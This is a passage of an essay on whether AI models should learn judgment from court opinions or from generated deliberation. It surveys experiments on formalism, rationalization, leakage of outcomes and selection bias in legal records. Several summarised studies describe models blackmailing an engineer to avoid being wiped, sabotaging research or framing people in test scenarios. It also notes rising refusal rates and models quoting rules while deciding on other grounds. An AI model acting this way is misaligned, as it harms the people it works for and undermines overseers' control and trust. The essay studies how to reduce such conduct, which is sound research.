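A perfect score is possible only where a correct answer exists, so this result mostly measures how accurately the law was applied. The war crimes appeal comes closer to testing judgment under ambiguity, and GPT-4o's performance there is harder to praise. Different panels of the real tribunal disagreed about specific direction, and neither of the precedents used in the experiment settled the question. A judge who gives great weight to whichever weak precedent is supplied will be predictable but may not decide well.

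### Did the models learn formalism from opinions?

Posner said in the lecture that AI learns from the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in opinions, and has no access to the motives behind it. This suggests that the models became formalists because they read only what judges write, and judges write like formalists even when they decide on other grounds.

Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tests this explanation, because neither varied what the model had trained on. To test it, a researcher would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with court opinions and one without, and test both on Horvat and Vuković. If the model without opinions also ignored the defendant's character, the formalism would have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the later training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions, since a request for a legal ruling is an instruction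 to apply the law.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the war crimes appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools. The students followed the law rather than their sympathies, much as GPT-4o later did. American students learn law largely by reading opinions, which could explain their formalism. But it could also come from taking exams that reward applying the rule, or from never having had to send anyone to prison.

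Judges are sometimes more disciplined than law students. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public, both divided in their views on issues such as climate change and marijuana. In one scenario, a police officer tells an anti-abortion family planning centre that a job applicant belongs to a pro-choice group. Judges with opposed outlooks reached similar results in cases that split the public. The law students were nearly as biased as the public, according to Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers*. The experienced judges, unlike the students, kept an irrelevant influence out of their decisions, which also counts against the realists' broader claims.

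Models don't always behave like formalists either. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) cast models as jurors in controversial criminal cases and found that ideology and affinity with the defendant drove some decisions. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences a person's view of everything else. But they were more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because somebody has wronged them.

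The clearest evidence comes from contract law. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five leading models whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and damages would fully compensate the other party. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models were very probably trained on much of the same published contract law. If so, models can give opposite advice despite sharing legal training text, and most of the difference must come from something else in how the companies built them.

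### The argument against training on opinions, and the replies

The sceptical view starts from the premise that judges' stated reasons often fail to explain their decisions, so it does not depend on the explanation of where GPT-4o's formalism came from. The experiments support this premise for cases where the law could favour either side, which are the cases that matter for judgment under ambiguity.

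The next premise is that written reasons don't show whether a decision was made on other grounds. The evidence for this is strong, since nobody could identify the sympathetic judges by reading their reasons.

The argument also requires that a model trained to predict such texts learns to defend a result rather than reach one. Whether it does depends on the format of the texts. Pretraining on *Ross* as published gives the model practice in defending a known result. Putting the ruling last avoids this, although the judge may still have chosen the ruling before working out the reasons.

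The best replies challenge the final premise, that learning to justify decisions does not amount to learning to make them.

One reply is that a reason can be good even if it didn't cause the decision it supports. Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they can prove it, and a student who reads the proof still learns why the theorem is true. Anthropic's written explanations of good conduct for Claude rely on the same point, since they never caused any past decision. The comparison with proofs is limited, though, because a proof shows that the opposite conclusion is false, whereas the federal judges produced competent arguments both for upholding the conviction and for overturning it. A model could learn both sets of arguments perfectly without learning which was better.

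Another reply is that having to write reasons rules out some results. A judge who wants to free Horvat because he apologised cannot write that down, and has to find a legal argument or vote the other way. Katz and Zamir, in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the expectation behind this practice, that writing reasons and having to answer for them makes judges think harder and keep closer to the law. They also note that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons, or none at all.

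The judges in the war crimes experiment had to give reasons, and the gap appeared anyway. But the requirement was mild. The Americans wrote 94 words on average, anonymously, about a fictional case that no higher court would review. A published opinion in a real case must constrain a judge more. Even so, the constraint is strongest where the law is clear, because a judge fails to find a legal argument for the preferred result only in those cases. On the question of specific direction, a judge could find an argument for either result within the hour.

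The most persuasive reply accepts that opinions leave out what influenced the judge, but counts this as an advantage. A model should not be more willing to convict a Serb than a Croat. If judges keep such influences out of their opinions, a model trained on the opinions learns the standard that judges profess without learning the bias, so on this view GPT-4o did better than the judges.

Posner and Saran are not so sure. They point out that GPT-4o resembled the law students, and most people would agree that the students were not qualified to be judges. Experienced judges may depart from a rule because they can tell when following it would be unjust, and a model that never departs from the rule will miss those cases.

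Which side is right depends on the influence in question. A general's remorse is irrelevant to what a criminal statute means. But a tenant might file a document one day late because she was in hospital, and stand to lose her home if the court refuses it. A good judge would probably want to know that before deciding how strictly to read the deadline. If the judge accepts the document and writes only about the wording of the deadline, the opinion omits something a model ought to learn. Opinions can leave out good influences as well as bad ones, so learning the professed standard has a drawback, which is likely to be greatest where a rule works badly.

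### Models that settle the answer before explaining it

If opinions are partly rationalizations, a model that imitates them might also become worse at giving faithful explanations, meaning ones that report what produced its answers. Posner doubts that models' explanations are faithful now. In the lecture, he said that models produce plausible legal arguments but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

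In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model reaches a decision. They studied two small, openly available models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out a reasoning trace before they answer. The models had to decide whether to use a software tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it wrote the first word of reasoning, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the decision from this activity.

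Given one case in which the model went on to use a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe told them apart more than 90% of the time, for both models and on both sets of test questions. The decision it detected at the start of the reasoning matched the one it detected at the end more than 80% of the time. So most decisions were already present before any visible reasoning, but in some of the remaining cases the reasoning may well have changed the outcome.

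The researchers also altered the early signal to test whether it causes the decision, which prediction alone can't show. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between cases with a tool and cases without one, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model worked. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and whether the difference was added or subtracted. Adding a difference taken from an unrelated kind of decision reversed none.

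Esakkiraja and colleagues found that after a model's decision was reversed, the model often used its reasoning to justify the new decision instead of resisting it. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Without intervention, the model reasoned that it had no way to play music and told the user so. When the researchers pushed it towards using a tool, it again noted that the user wanted the song and that the function was a volume control, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

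The experiment shows that a model can write fluent reasons for a decision that somebody else imposed on it. This resembles Hutcheson's hunch, except that he reached his hunches without outside interference. The experiment is weaker evidence about what a model does without such interference, and choosing a tool is much simpler than deciding an appeal.

The experiment also did not involve special training on court opinions, so models don't need such training to start rationalizing. Whether it would make them rationalize more remains untested. One could train two copies of a model on the same opinions, with the ruling first for one copy and last for the other, and then use a probe to measure how early each copy settles on its answer in new cases. If the ruling-first copy settled earlier, and then kept its answer despite evidence that should change it, the sceptics would have a much stronger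 case.

Spamann and Klöhn's design can be used to check whether a model's written reasons match its decisions without access to its internal activity. A researcher changes one feature of a case, runs the case many times, and compares what affected the decisions with what the written reasons mention. The American judges did badly on this test because they wrote about precedent while their votes varied with the defendant's character. In the same appeal, GPT-4o's decisions varied with precedent but not with the defendant's character, so its written dismissal of sympathy as irrelevant was an accurate description of its behaviour.

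## The view that deliberation should be written for the model

A judge writes for the parties and for later courts, so an opinion can omit what a model most needs to learn. A developer who has a model write the deliberation can choose the dilemma, specify what the reasoning should cover and reject drafts that fall short. The developer also starts from written principles and doesn't have to work out which of a court's old opinions gave the real reasons.

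OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early version of this method, which the company used on its o-series reasoning models. For each request, OpenAI inserted the relevant part of its human-written safety policy into the model's instructions and had the model, not people, write the reasoning and an answer. It then removed the policy from the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so the model had to learn what the policy said and how to apply it. OpenAI then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that could see the policy scored the answers.

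In OpenAI's published sample, a user asks in a simple letter code how to take payments for a website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. Once decoded, the request falls in what Hart would call the core of the rule.

Requests in the penumbra are harder. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website hosted by the class. A rule against writing cyberattacks forbids help with this harmless exercise. The team fine-tuned two small open models on about 500 requests, with reasoning that drew either on detailed rules or on brief rules plus illustrative cases. They then had another model repeatedly reword harmful requests to try to make the trained models comply. This worked on the Llama model 38%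 of the time after training with detailed rules and 30% after training with cases, compared with 44% before training. On the other model, the success rates after the two kinds of training differed by about one percentage point. The results modestly support Caputo's view that principles need cases, although these cases were illustrations rather than institutional decisions.

### Teaching Claude to explain its advice

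*Teaching Claude Why* provides the fullest evidence for writing deliberation specifically for the model. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in invented emergencies where it acts on its own with software tools. In one, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that a man who is about to have Claude wiped is having an affair. Claude can accept the decision or blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

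The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned the model on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a situation very like the test.

They then generated new answers under extra instructions, which they deleted before training, much as OpenAI had deleted its policy. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The assistant resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but explained its reasons more fully. In a sample written without the instructions, a boat-repair assistant mostly discusses its goals and dismisses sabotage in two sentences. In a sample written with them, an assistant calls the measure of its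 performance unfair, explains why it still won't falsify the data, and plans to object through proper channels. Training on answers written with the instructions cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

In the most efficient dataset, the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, and asked the AI for advice. In one example, a power grid's automated defences may not affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The rule dates from 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers have begun to exploit the approval delay. The grid's security architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude asks what went wrong in 2019, suggests different limits for reversible and irreversible measures, and looks for ways to speed up the approvals.

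| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with fuller reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, enlarged | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

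The advice set therefore did as well as a set 28 times its size, although it resembled the test much less. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. This matters for transfer, because a model might otherwise learn only to recognise scenarios like Kyle's.

### How the advice was made, and what mattered

Kutasov's team produced the advice in six steps:

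1. Divide Anthropic's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a hard and fairly important problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude revise the message, for instance by cutting background that a real user wouldn't bother to type.
5. Generate an answer under instructions that encourage Claude to follow the constitution.
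6. Have Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

The team then left out individual steps to see which mattered. Without the revision of the user's message, misbehaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without Claude's final rewriting of the answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, even though the dilemmas were well chosen and the answers already had some guidance from the constitution.

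The gap between 19% and 1% shows that better answers helped, but not which improvement was responsible, because rewriting an answer can change its advice, tone and length as well as its explanation. The result therefore doesn't prove that reasons matter more than verdicts, though Kutasov and colleagues come close to reading it that way.

The "reasoning" in these datasets is the explanation that the user sees, not a private trace, because Kutasov's team switched off Claude's extended thinking. In this the advice resembles a court opinion. It also shares the feature that sceptics dislike in opinions, since the writer already has a draft answer when it writes the final explanation. Yet training on these explanations changed what Claude did about Kyle, which should not have happened if they could teach a model only how to justify itself. This is a better reply to the sceptics than any of the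 arguments about judges.

The reply is limited, however, because the test did not require the judgment under ambiguity that the training conversations did. Nobody seriously doubts that blackmailing Kyle is wrong, so a model needs firmness more than discernment to pass. The scores don't show whether the training made Claude's advice about power grids any wiser.

None of the experiments used institutional records. The results add to the case for training on whole opinions and not just outcomes, but they can't show whether opinions would work better or worse than generated advice. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of a model on equal amounts of each and test them on dilemmas from neither source.

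### Separating the reasons from the rest

Smaller experiments come closer to isolating the effect of reasons. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to box its final answers to mathematics questions. When they asked it about other things, such as gift ideas, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer began with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%. But a sentence unrelated to boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5%. The researchers have no explanation for this. Some of the apparent benefit of reasons may come from the extra text alone.

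They also trained models on advice about topics that affect animals, such as pest control. One version gave the animals' suffering as a reason, while another kept the recommendation but replaced that reason with practical ones. A model trained on the second version might recommend a live mousetrap because it is cleaner. In new conversations, models trained on the first version showed more concern for animals. Changing the reasons while keeping the verdict is the comparison that matters for court opinions. However, the score measured how much concern a reply expressed, so a model could have scored well by learning to mention suffering without changing any of its recommendations.

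Results from reinforcement learning suggest that a model learns little from hard cases alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a model at OpenAI generate realistic conversations involving competing values or uncertain facts, each with criteria for a good response. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI had built separately, the trained model beat one with the same amount of ordinary training. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of using the criteria, they found no significant gain on any of the ten tests they checked.

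Likewise, the facts of *Ross* make a good exercise, but a model would probably gain little from practising on them if the score ignored how it handled the missing temperature. With suitable scoring criteria, practice in one field can improve a model's performance in many others. A model that practised only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. The case for training on court opinions depends on this kind of transfer, but so far the clearer evidence for it comes from generated material.

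### Explaining the principles before giving examples

A developer can also explain the principles in ordinary documents before showing the model any examples. Kutasov's team tried this with generated documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a model that had started from an earlier stage of training. Model Spec Midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues proposed in May 2026, develops the idea. After pretraining, the developer trains the model on generated documents about a specification of its values, and then on examples of the behaviour.

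The purpose is to settle what the examples mean, as the court's explanation did in the park cases. In one experiment, one group of models trained on documents that connected a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and another group trained on documents that connected it with America. Both groups then trained on the same examples of favouring cream cheese. If the documents have the intended effect, the first group should come to favour affordability in general, and the second should become more pro-American.

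Li's group also used scenarios like Kyle's. Their specification taught a philosophy of impermanence, which presumably makes an AI more willing to accept being shut down. They reported that Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68% of the time at first, 48% after training on examples alone, and 5% after training on the documents and then the examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, retested the released models and found 67%, 48% and 3%. The documents added much less for Qwen3-32B. Examples alone reduced misbehaviour to 14%, and documents plus examples reduced it to 11% in the retest.

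The cream cheese result proved less reliable. A model that reads documents praising America may become more pro-American whether or not it sees any cheese. Baines and colleagues therefore asked whether documents and examples do more together than separately. If *T* is the strength of the attitude, the test is whether

(*T* with both − *T* with examples only) − (*T* with documents only − *T* with neither) > 0.

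The experiment covered six models and two attitudes. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could have been due to chance.

Their main experiment used material closer to an institution's records. They invented a shipping authority whose AI clerks assign crews to voyages under a charter, and had models write its archive of incident reports, meeting minutes, audits and case studies. One model read this archive and then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the process with 164 of the assignments (2%) favouring the cheaper crew over the charter's, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

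In conversation, the second model still knew and endorsed the charter about as much as the first. Some models that had gone through reinforcement learning quoted the charter in their reasoning before choosing the cheaper crew. Like the American judges who cited precedents, these models cited the charter but decided on other grounds, so text written for the model does not protect against rationalization.

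Two other results favour documents with cases in them. When the later training covered only five of the charter's seven deciding rules, reading the archive raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. Court opinions are full of worked examples, though few are as tidy as these. The charter always picks exactly one crew if any crew qualifies, so the experiment tests whether a model follows a rule that gives a definite answer. The results might differ for a vague rule.

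### What generated text gains and loses

The main advantage of generated deliberation is that developers can revise it, whereas they can't ask Judge Shanker to improve *Ross*. The rewriting step improved Claude's behaviour more than any other step the researchers tested. Developers can also generate cases that existing records lack. Kutasov's team started from a description of the behaviour that worried them, and no archive contains thousands of decisions about whether an AI should resist being switched off.

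But text written for the model can reproduce its author's faults. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice because Claude Opus 4, the more capable model, was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. They also tried selecting training answers with the model that scored Claude's responses in ordinary training. This worked even worse than keeping the well-behaved transcripts, and they think the scoring model had poor judgment about such situations. However, a model can write better advice than its own behaviour would suggest. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the original tests, yet the advice it wrote when given the constitution nearly eliminated the problem.

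The power grid example has a subtler fault. Claude gives the architect plenty to think about but declines to recommend a limit, saying the decision belongs to people who know the grid. That is reasonable for an adviser, but a court has to give the parties a judgment. Thousands of answers like Claude's might teach a model to hand difficult decisions back to the user rather than commit to an answer. The OpenAI training may have had a similar side effect, since refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

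Generated dilemmas also have no consequences. The architect doesn't exist, and no city lost power because Claude's advice was bad. This matters mainly because real stakes give other people reasons to look for mistakes. In *Ross*, the prosecution and the defence each looked for weaknesses in the other's case, and then the judges did the same with each other's arguments. In the advice pipeline, Claude wrote the dilemma, the answer and the revision, so any consideration Claude tends to overlook will probably be missing from all three.

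Using several models from one company helps less than it seems to. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which combines OpenAI's method with Anthropic's, one Claude model wrote the documents, another wrote the questions and a third scored the answers during reinforcement learning. Only the answers in the fine-tuning data came from a different family, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A developer can ask for a dissent, but it isn't independent if the same model writes both opinions.

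Training on text that a model didn't write may also weaken its abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model on explanations rewritten either by GPT-4.1 or by the Qwen model itself. With GPT-4.1's versions, the model acquired the intended trait more strongly, but its performance on graduate-level science questions fell further. The likely cause is that GPT-4.1's prose differs from the Qwen model's own. A judge's prose presumably differs even more, so training on court opinions might cause a similar loss, although the experiment didn't include anything written by people.

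### Real cases with rewritten deliberation

A developer can use more than one source. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company Nvidia's account of its largest language model, describes both generated moral reasoning and legal material that starts from real records. For the moral reasoning, Nvidia took multiple-choice questions built from two research collections of everyday situations, norms and actions, and had a Qwen model write reasoning for a sample of them. Nvidia gives no result for this set alone, so its value is unknown.

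For the legal part, a Qwen model wrote 5.4 million summaries of court decisions. Nvidia added these and 14 other legal datasets to the late pretraining of a smaller model, whose average score on the LegalBench test rose from 64.6 to 74.7. The mixture included actual regulations and judicial ethics opinions as well as generated questions, so we can't tell from a single score which of them helped. Summaries seem poorly suited to teaching judgment anyway, because they keep the result and the main reasons but drop most of the extra facts, which Caputo thinks later cases may need.

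A more promising hybrid would keep the facts and arguments of a real dispute and rewrite only the weighing. For *Ross*, the writer model would receive the testimony, the statute, the standard of review and both sides' submissions. It would draft a decision, then revise it against written criteria, such as citing evidence for every inference and answering the losing side's best argument. An editor could check the draft against the two published opinions and reject it if it ignored either Shanker's objection about the lack of any temperature reading or Deahl's about what everybody knows about parked cars. This would give generated text some of the independent criticism it lacks. If the student model did the rewriting itself, it might also avoid the loss of ability that comes from copying someone else's prose.

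Builders of legal datasets already use stronger models to write reasoning for real cases, and some medical datasets reconstruct a doctor's reasoning from a published case report. In all such work, a model that has seen the outcome may reason backwards from it, as the sceptics say judges do. Removing the ruling from the model's source material is easy, but a model whose pretraining data included *Ross* may have memorized the outcome.

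## Can hindsight and selection in the records be corrected?

Even after an editor deletes the ruling from a court opinion, the account of the facts can reveal the outcome. If it says that a worker "failed to provide any evidence of the bonus", the judge probably decided that the bonus was not due.

### Wording that gives away the outcome

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much this kind of leakage helps a model predict rulings. They studied 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One decision often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so the models predicted the result of each claim separately. The possible results were a win for the worker, a loss, or "other", which covered interim steps such as an order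 for more evidence.

For each claim, the models received a description a few words long and a summary of the facts, usually about 80 words, instead of the decision itself. Language models had written both, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summaries. Two law PhD students who specialise in employment law then read the texts for 1,128 test claims. For 289 claims (25.6%), at least one student thought the text revealed the outcome. Telling a model to omit the outcome is therefore not enough, which is a problem for any plan to have a model rewrite old cases as exercises.

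The team's most revealing experiments used a simple model that counts three-word phrases. It learned how strongly each of 5,000 phrases pointed to each result. "Claimant failed to", for example, pointed to a loss. Watson and colleagues had a language model pick out the phrases that gave away the result, and it chose 200 (4%). They then tested the simple model with only these phrases, with the phrases removed from the test claims, and with the phrases removed before training.

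They scored each version by Macro-F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. For each result, precision *P* is the share of the model's predictions of that result that were correct, and recall *R* is the share of claims with that result that the model predicted correctly. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three results. A model that always predicted a loss would score about 22.

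| What the predictor could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, but no revealing ones in the test | 60.85 |
| No revealing phrases in training | 61.62 |
| Human experts reading the same texts | About 51 |

The 200 phrases were enough to beat the experts, yet a model trained without them did almost as well as one trained with them. Both results are possible if other phrases carry much the same information. Those phrases might describe facts that both sides knew before the hearing, such as how long the worker had been in the job. Watson and colleagues favour this reading, and conclude that researchers can use old judgments if they check them for leakage first. But the remaining phrases might also reveal the result in ways the check missed.

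The check was rough. A law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73%. The language model agreed with the professor on 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. One of the phrases it picked, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name for a claim over unpaid wages. The phrase may predict a win only because such claims often succeed, which a lawyer would also take into account.

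The low score also reflects less badly on the experts than it seems to, because their guidelines suggested spending about a minute and a half on each claim, while the model had learned from some 32,000 claims how each kind usually ends.

### Documents written before the decision

A stronger test compares a judgment with a document written before anyone knew the result. Few courts publish such documents, but the European Court of Human Rights does. When a complaint needs an answer from the state, the court often sends the government a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions. In a Hungarian case, it asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. The court often publishes these summaries years before the judgment.

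Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained three kinds of model to predict whether the court would find a violation, once on the early summaries and questions and once on the facts section of the final judgments in the same cases. The table gives the range of Macro-F1 scores across the three kinds of model, on the same scale as before.

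| Year of the test cases | Early summaries | Facts in the final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58–66 | 75–82 |
| 2017 | 64–66 | 78–84 |
| 2018 | 64–67 | 78–86 |
| 2019 | 60–65 | 79–92 |
| 2020 | 57–61 | 56–62 |

In four of the five years, the models did far better with the judgments. In 2020 that advantage disappeared because the scores on judgments fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues looked hard for a reason but found none.

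The gap may have causes other than hindsight. The early summary gives the applicant's side, while the judgment adds the government's answer and whatever the court found out in between. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, similarly notes that JURI SAYS, the same researchers' online forecasting system, receives only some of the information the judges considered. Document length does not seem to explain the gap, since the simplest model scored about as well as before when the researchers cut the judgments' facts to the length of the early summaries.

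The two more advanced models usually beat the simplest one on the judgments, but rarely on the early summaries. So any extra information they extracted came mostly from text that judges wrote after the decision.

Masking phrases lowered the score of Watson's model by less than a point, while switching to the early summaries lowered the scores of Medvedeva's models by 14 to 30 points in 2019. The courts and models differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Still, the contrast suggests that masking removes only the most obvious hindsight. It can't undo a judge's choice of which facts to mention. In the case of the dog in the hot car, for example, no list of phrases would have caught the majority's remark that the car seemed to be in the shade.

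The better remedy is to build exercises from the documents the parties filed. In the employment tribunal, these are the worker's claim form and the employer's response form, but researchers can rarely get them.

Filings would also supply the lawyers' arguments. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, point out that many popular legal datasets consist of text by judges, who rule only on the claims that lawyers put to them. If an opinion on a worker's dismissal never mentions discrimination, there may have been none, or the worker's lawyer may not have thought of it. A model trained only on opinions can't learn to distinguish these cases, or learn what a judge chose to ignore. Some datasets partly fix this by recording the violations the applicant alleged as well as those the court found.

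Even a perfect set of filings won't help if the model has memorized the case's outcome. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from programming contests. GPT-4 could solve most problems from before September 2021, when its training data ended, but not later ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorized solutions. The same check works on court cases, by comparing a model's results on decisions from before and after the end of its training data. A sharp drop points to memorization, although the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. For exercises, the safest cases are those decided after the model's pretraining data ended, but there are far fewer of them.

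### Which disputes reach a judgment

Even records free of hindsight could overrepresent unusual cases. Every kind of deliberation record has this problem, since medical journals favour rare diseases, governments choose which estimates to declassify, and ethics committees keep most of their advice confidential. Court records have it mainly because most disputes settle before a judge decides them.

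George Priest, a law professor, and Benjamin Klein, an economist, argued in 1984 that the disputes that don't settle are mostly close ones. The reasoning starts from what each side expects a trial to bring. Suppose a worker would receive a sum *J* if she won. She puts her chance of winning at *p*, her employer puts it at *q*, and a trial would cost them *c* and *d* respectively. She will accept any offer above *pJ* − *c*, and the employer will pay anything up to *qJ* + *d*. No offer suits both of them if

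(*p* − *q*)*J* > *c* + *d*.

If the claim is worth £20,000 and a trial would cost each side £3,000, they go to court only when the worker's estimate of her chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points higher than her employer's. If she estimates 80% and the employer 40%, for instance, she will accept no less than £13,000 and the employer will pay at most £11,000.

In a clear dispute, both lawyers expect roughly the same result, so the parties settle. In a close one, a lawyer's estimate can change a lot depending on how they view one witness. If each lawyer slightly overrates their own side, their estimates may then differ enough for the case to go to trial.

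The argument assumes that both sides have similar information and the same amount at stake. When they don't, some clear disputes still reach judgment. An employer that fears many similar claims may fight one it expects to lose, and a worker without a lawyer may pursue a hopeless claim to the end.

Under their assumptions, Priest and Klein expected plaintiffs to win about half of the cases that went to trial. In the tribunal data, workers won 45% of the claims that Watson's team labelled as wins or losses. That figure doesn't support the theory, despite being close to half, because the team counted settled and withdrawn claims as losses. A worker who accepted £10,000 to drop her claim would therefore be labelled as having lost, and a model trained on these labels would learn to classify a good settlement as a loss.

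### Weighting the record

Statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of selection. Suppose that 1,000 disputes arise, 900 clear and 100 close, and that 5% of the clear ones and 50% of the close ones reach judgment.

| Kind of dispute | Disputes | Share reaching judgment | Judgments | Weight | Judgments × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 5% | 45 | 20 | 900 |
| Close | 100 | 50% | 50 | 2 | 100 |
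| Total | 1,000 | 9.5% | 95 | | 1,000 |

Close disputes make up 10% of all disputes but 50 of the 95 judgments, or 53%. Weighting the judgments can restore the original mix. Each judgment gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a dispute of its kind reaches judgment, which is 1/0.05 = 20 for a clear dispute and 1/0.5 = 2 for a close one. In training, an error on a case with a weight of 20 counts 20 times as much as it would without weighting.

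Nobody knows the real percentages, because settlements are mostly private. If only 2% of clear disputes reached judgment, the right weight would be 50, so the same 45 judgments would represent 2,250 disputes. Close disputes would then make up about 4% of the total instead of 10%.

Someone also has to sort the judgments into clear and close. Hindsight affects this step too, because a judge who has settled a close question may write as if the answer had been obvious. The 45 clear disputes that reached judgment may also differ from the 855 that didn't, because they involved at least one party who was stubborn, badly advised or short of legal help.

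Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. A common formula for it is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each example. By this formula, these 95 judgments are equivalent to about 55 equally weighted ones.

Dataset builders often add further selection of their own. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, produced the case summaries that Watson's team later used. They began with 52,339 tribunal cases and removed those with a one-page decision, many of which recorded only that the worker had withdrawn or that the employer hadn't responded. That left 19,090. They then dropped the cases in which GPT-4 had found no substantial facts or claims, which left 14,582, or 28% of the original total. Removing one-page decisions is reasonable because they contain no reasoning to learn from, but it presumably also removed many of the clearest disputes, which a developer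 would need to restore the original mix of cases.

The European Court of Human Rights offers more hope of correcting for selection because it counts the applications it rejects. In 2020 it processed 41,700 applications and dismissed 37,289, about 89%, as inadmissible, often because the applicant had missed a deadline. Yet the court found a violation in 342 of the 509 test cases that Medvedeva's team took from that year, about two thirds. A model that treated those cases as typical would badly overestimate an applicant's chances. A developer could use the court's totals to correct at least the overall rate.

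### Whether a surplus of hard cases does harm

Restoring the original mix of easy and close cases may be the wrong aim for teaching judgment. A model learns to weigh considerations from cases in which they conflict, so a record in which 53% of cases are close is better for that purpose than one in which 10% are. If a model were taught Hart's rule against vehicles in the park with 900 motorcycles and 100 electric bicycles, most of the examples would be wasted, because it would learn nothing more from the motorcycles after the first few.

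The danger is that the model learns to doubt even clear answers. Suppose a worker asks whether her employer can refuse to pay her for hours she has worked, just because business is slow. The answer is almost certainly no. A model that has read mostly contested wage claims might tell her that tribunals consider all the circumstances and could go either way, and she might then settle for half of what the employer owes her.

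The size of this danger depends on what drove the selection. If disputes reach court because of features recorded in the file, a surplus of hard cases needn't distort the model's answers. The 45 clear disputes in the example still end the way clear disputes do, and a capable model can learn from them that such cases are clear. But if selection depends on the outcome, or on something the file doesn't show, the record gives the wrong odds even for cases whose facts are identical in the file.

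The US Supreme Court hears only about one in a hundred of the cases people ask it to take, and the justices tend to choose those in which they suspect the lower court was wrong. In recent decades the court has reversed the lower court in about two thirds of the cases it decided. Federal appeals courts, which can't refuse most appeals, reverse in roughly a tenth of cases or fewer. A model trained mainly on Supreme Court opinions might learn to treat most decisions under appeal as mistaken.

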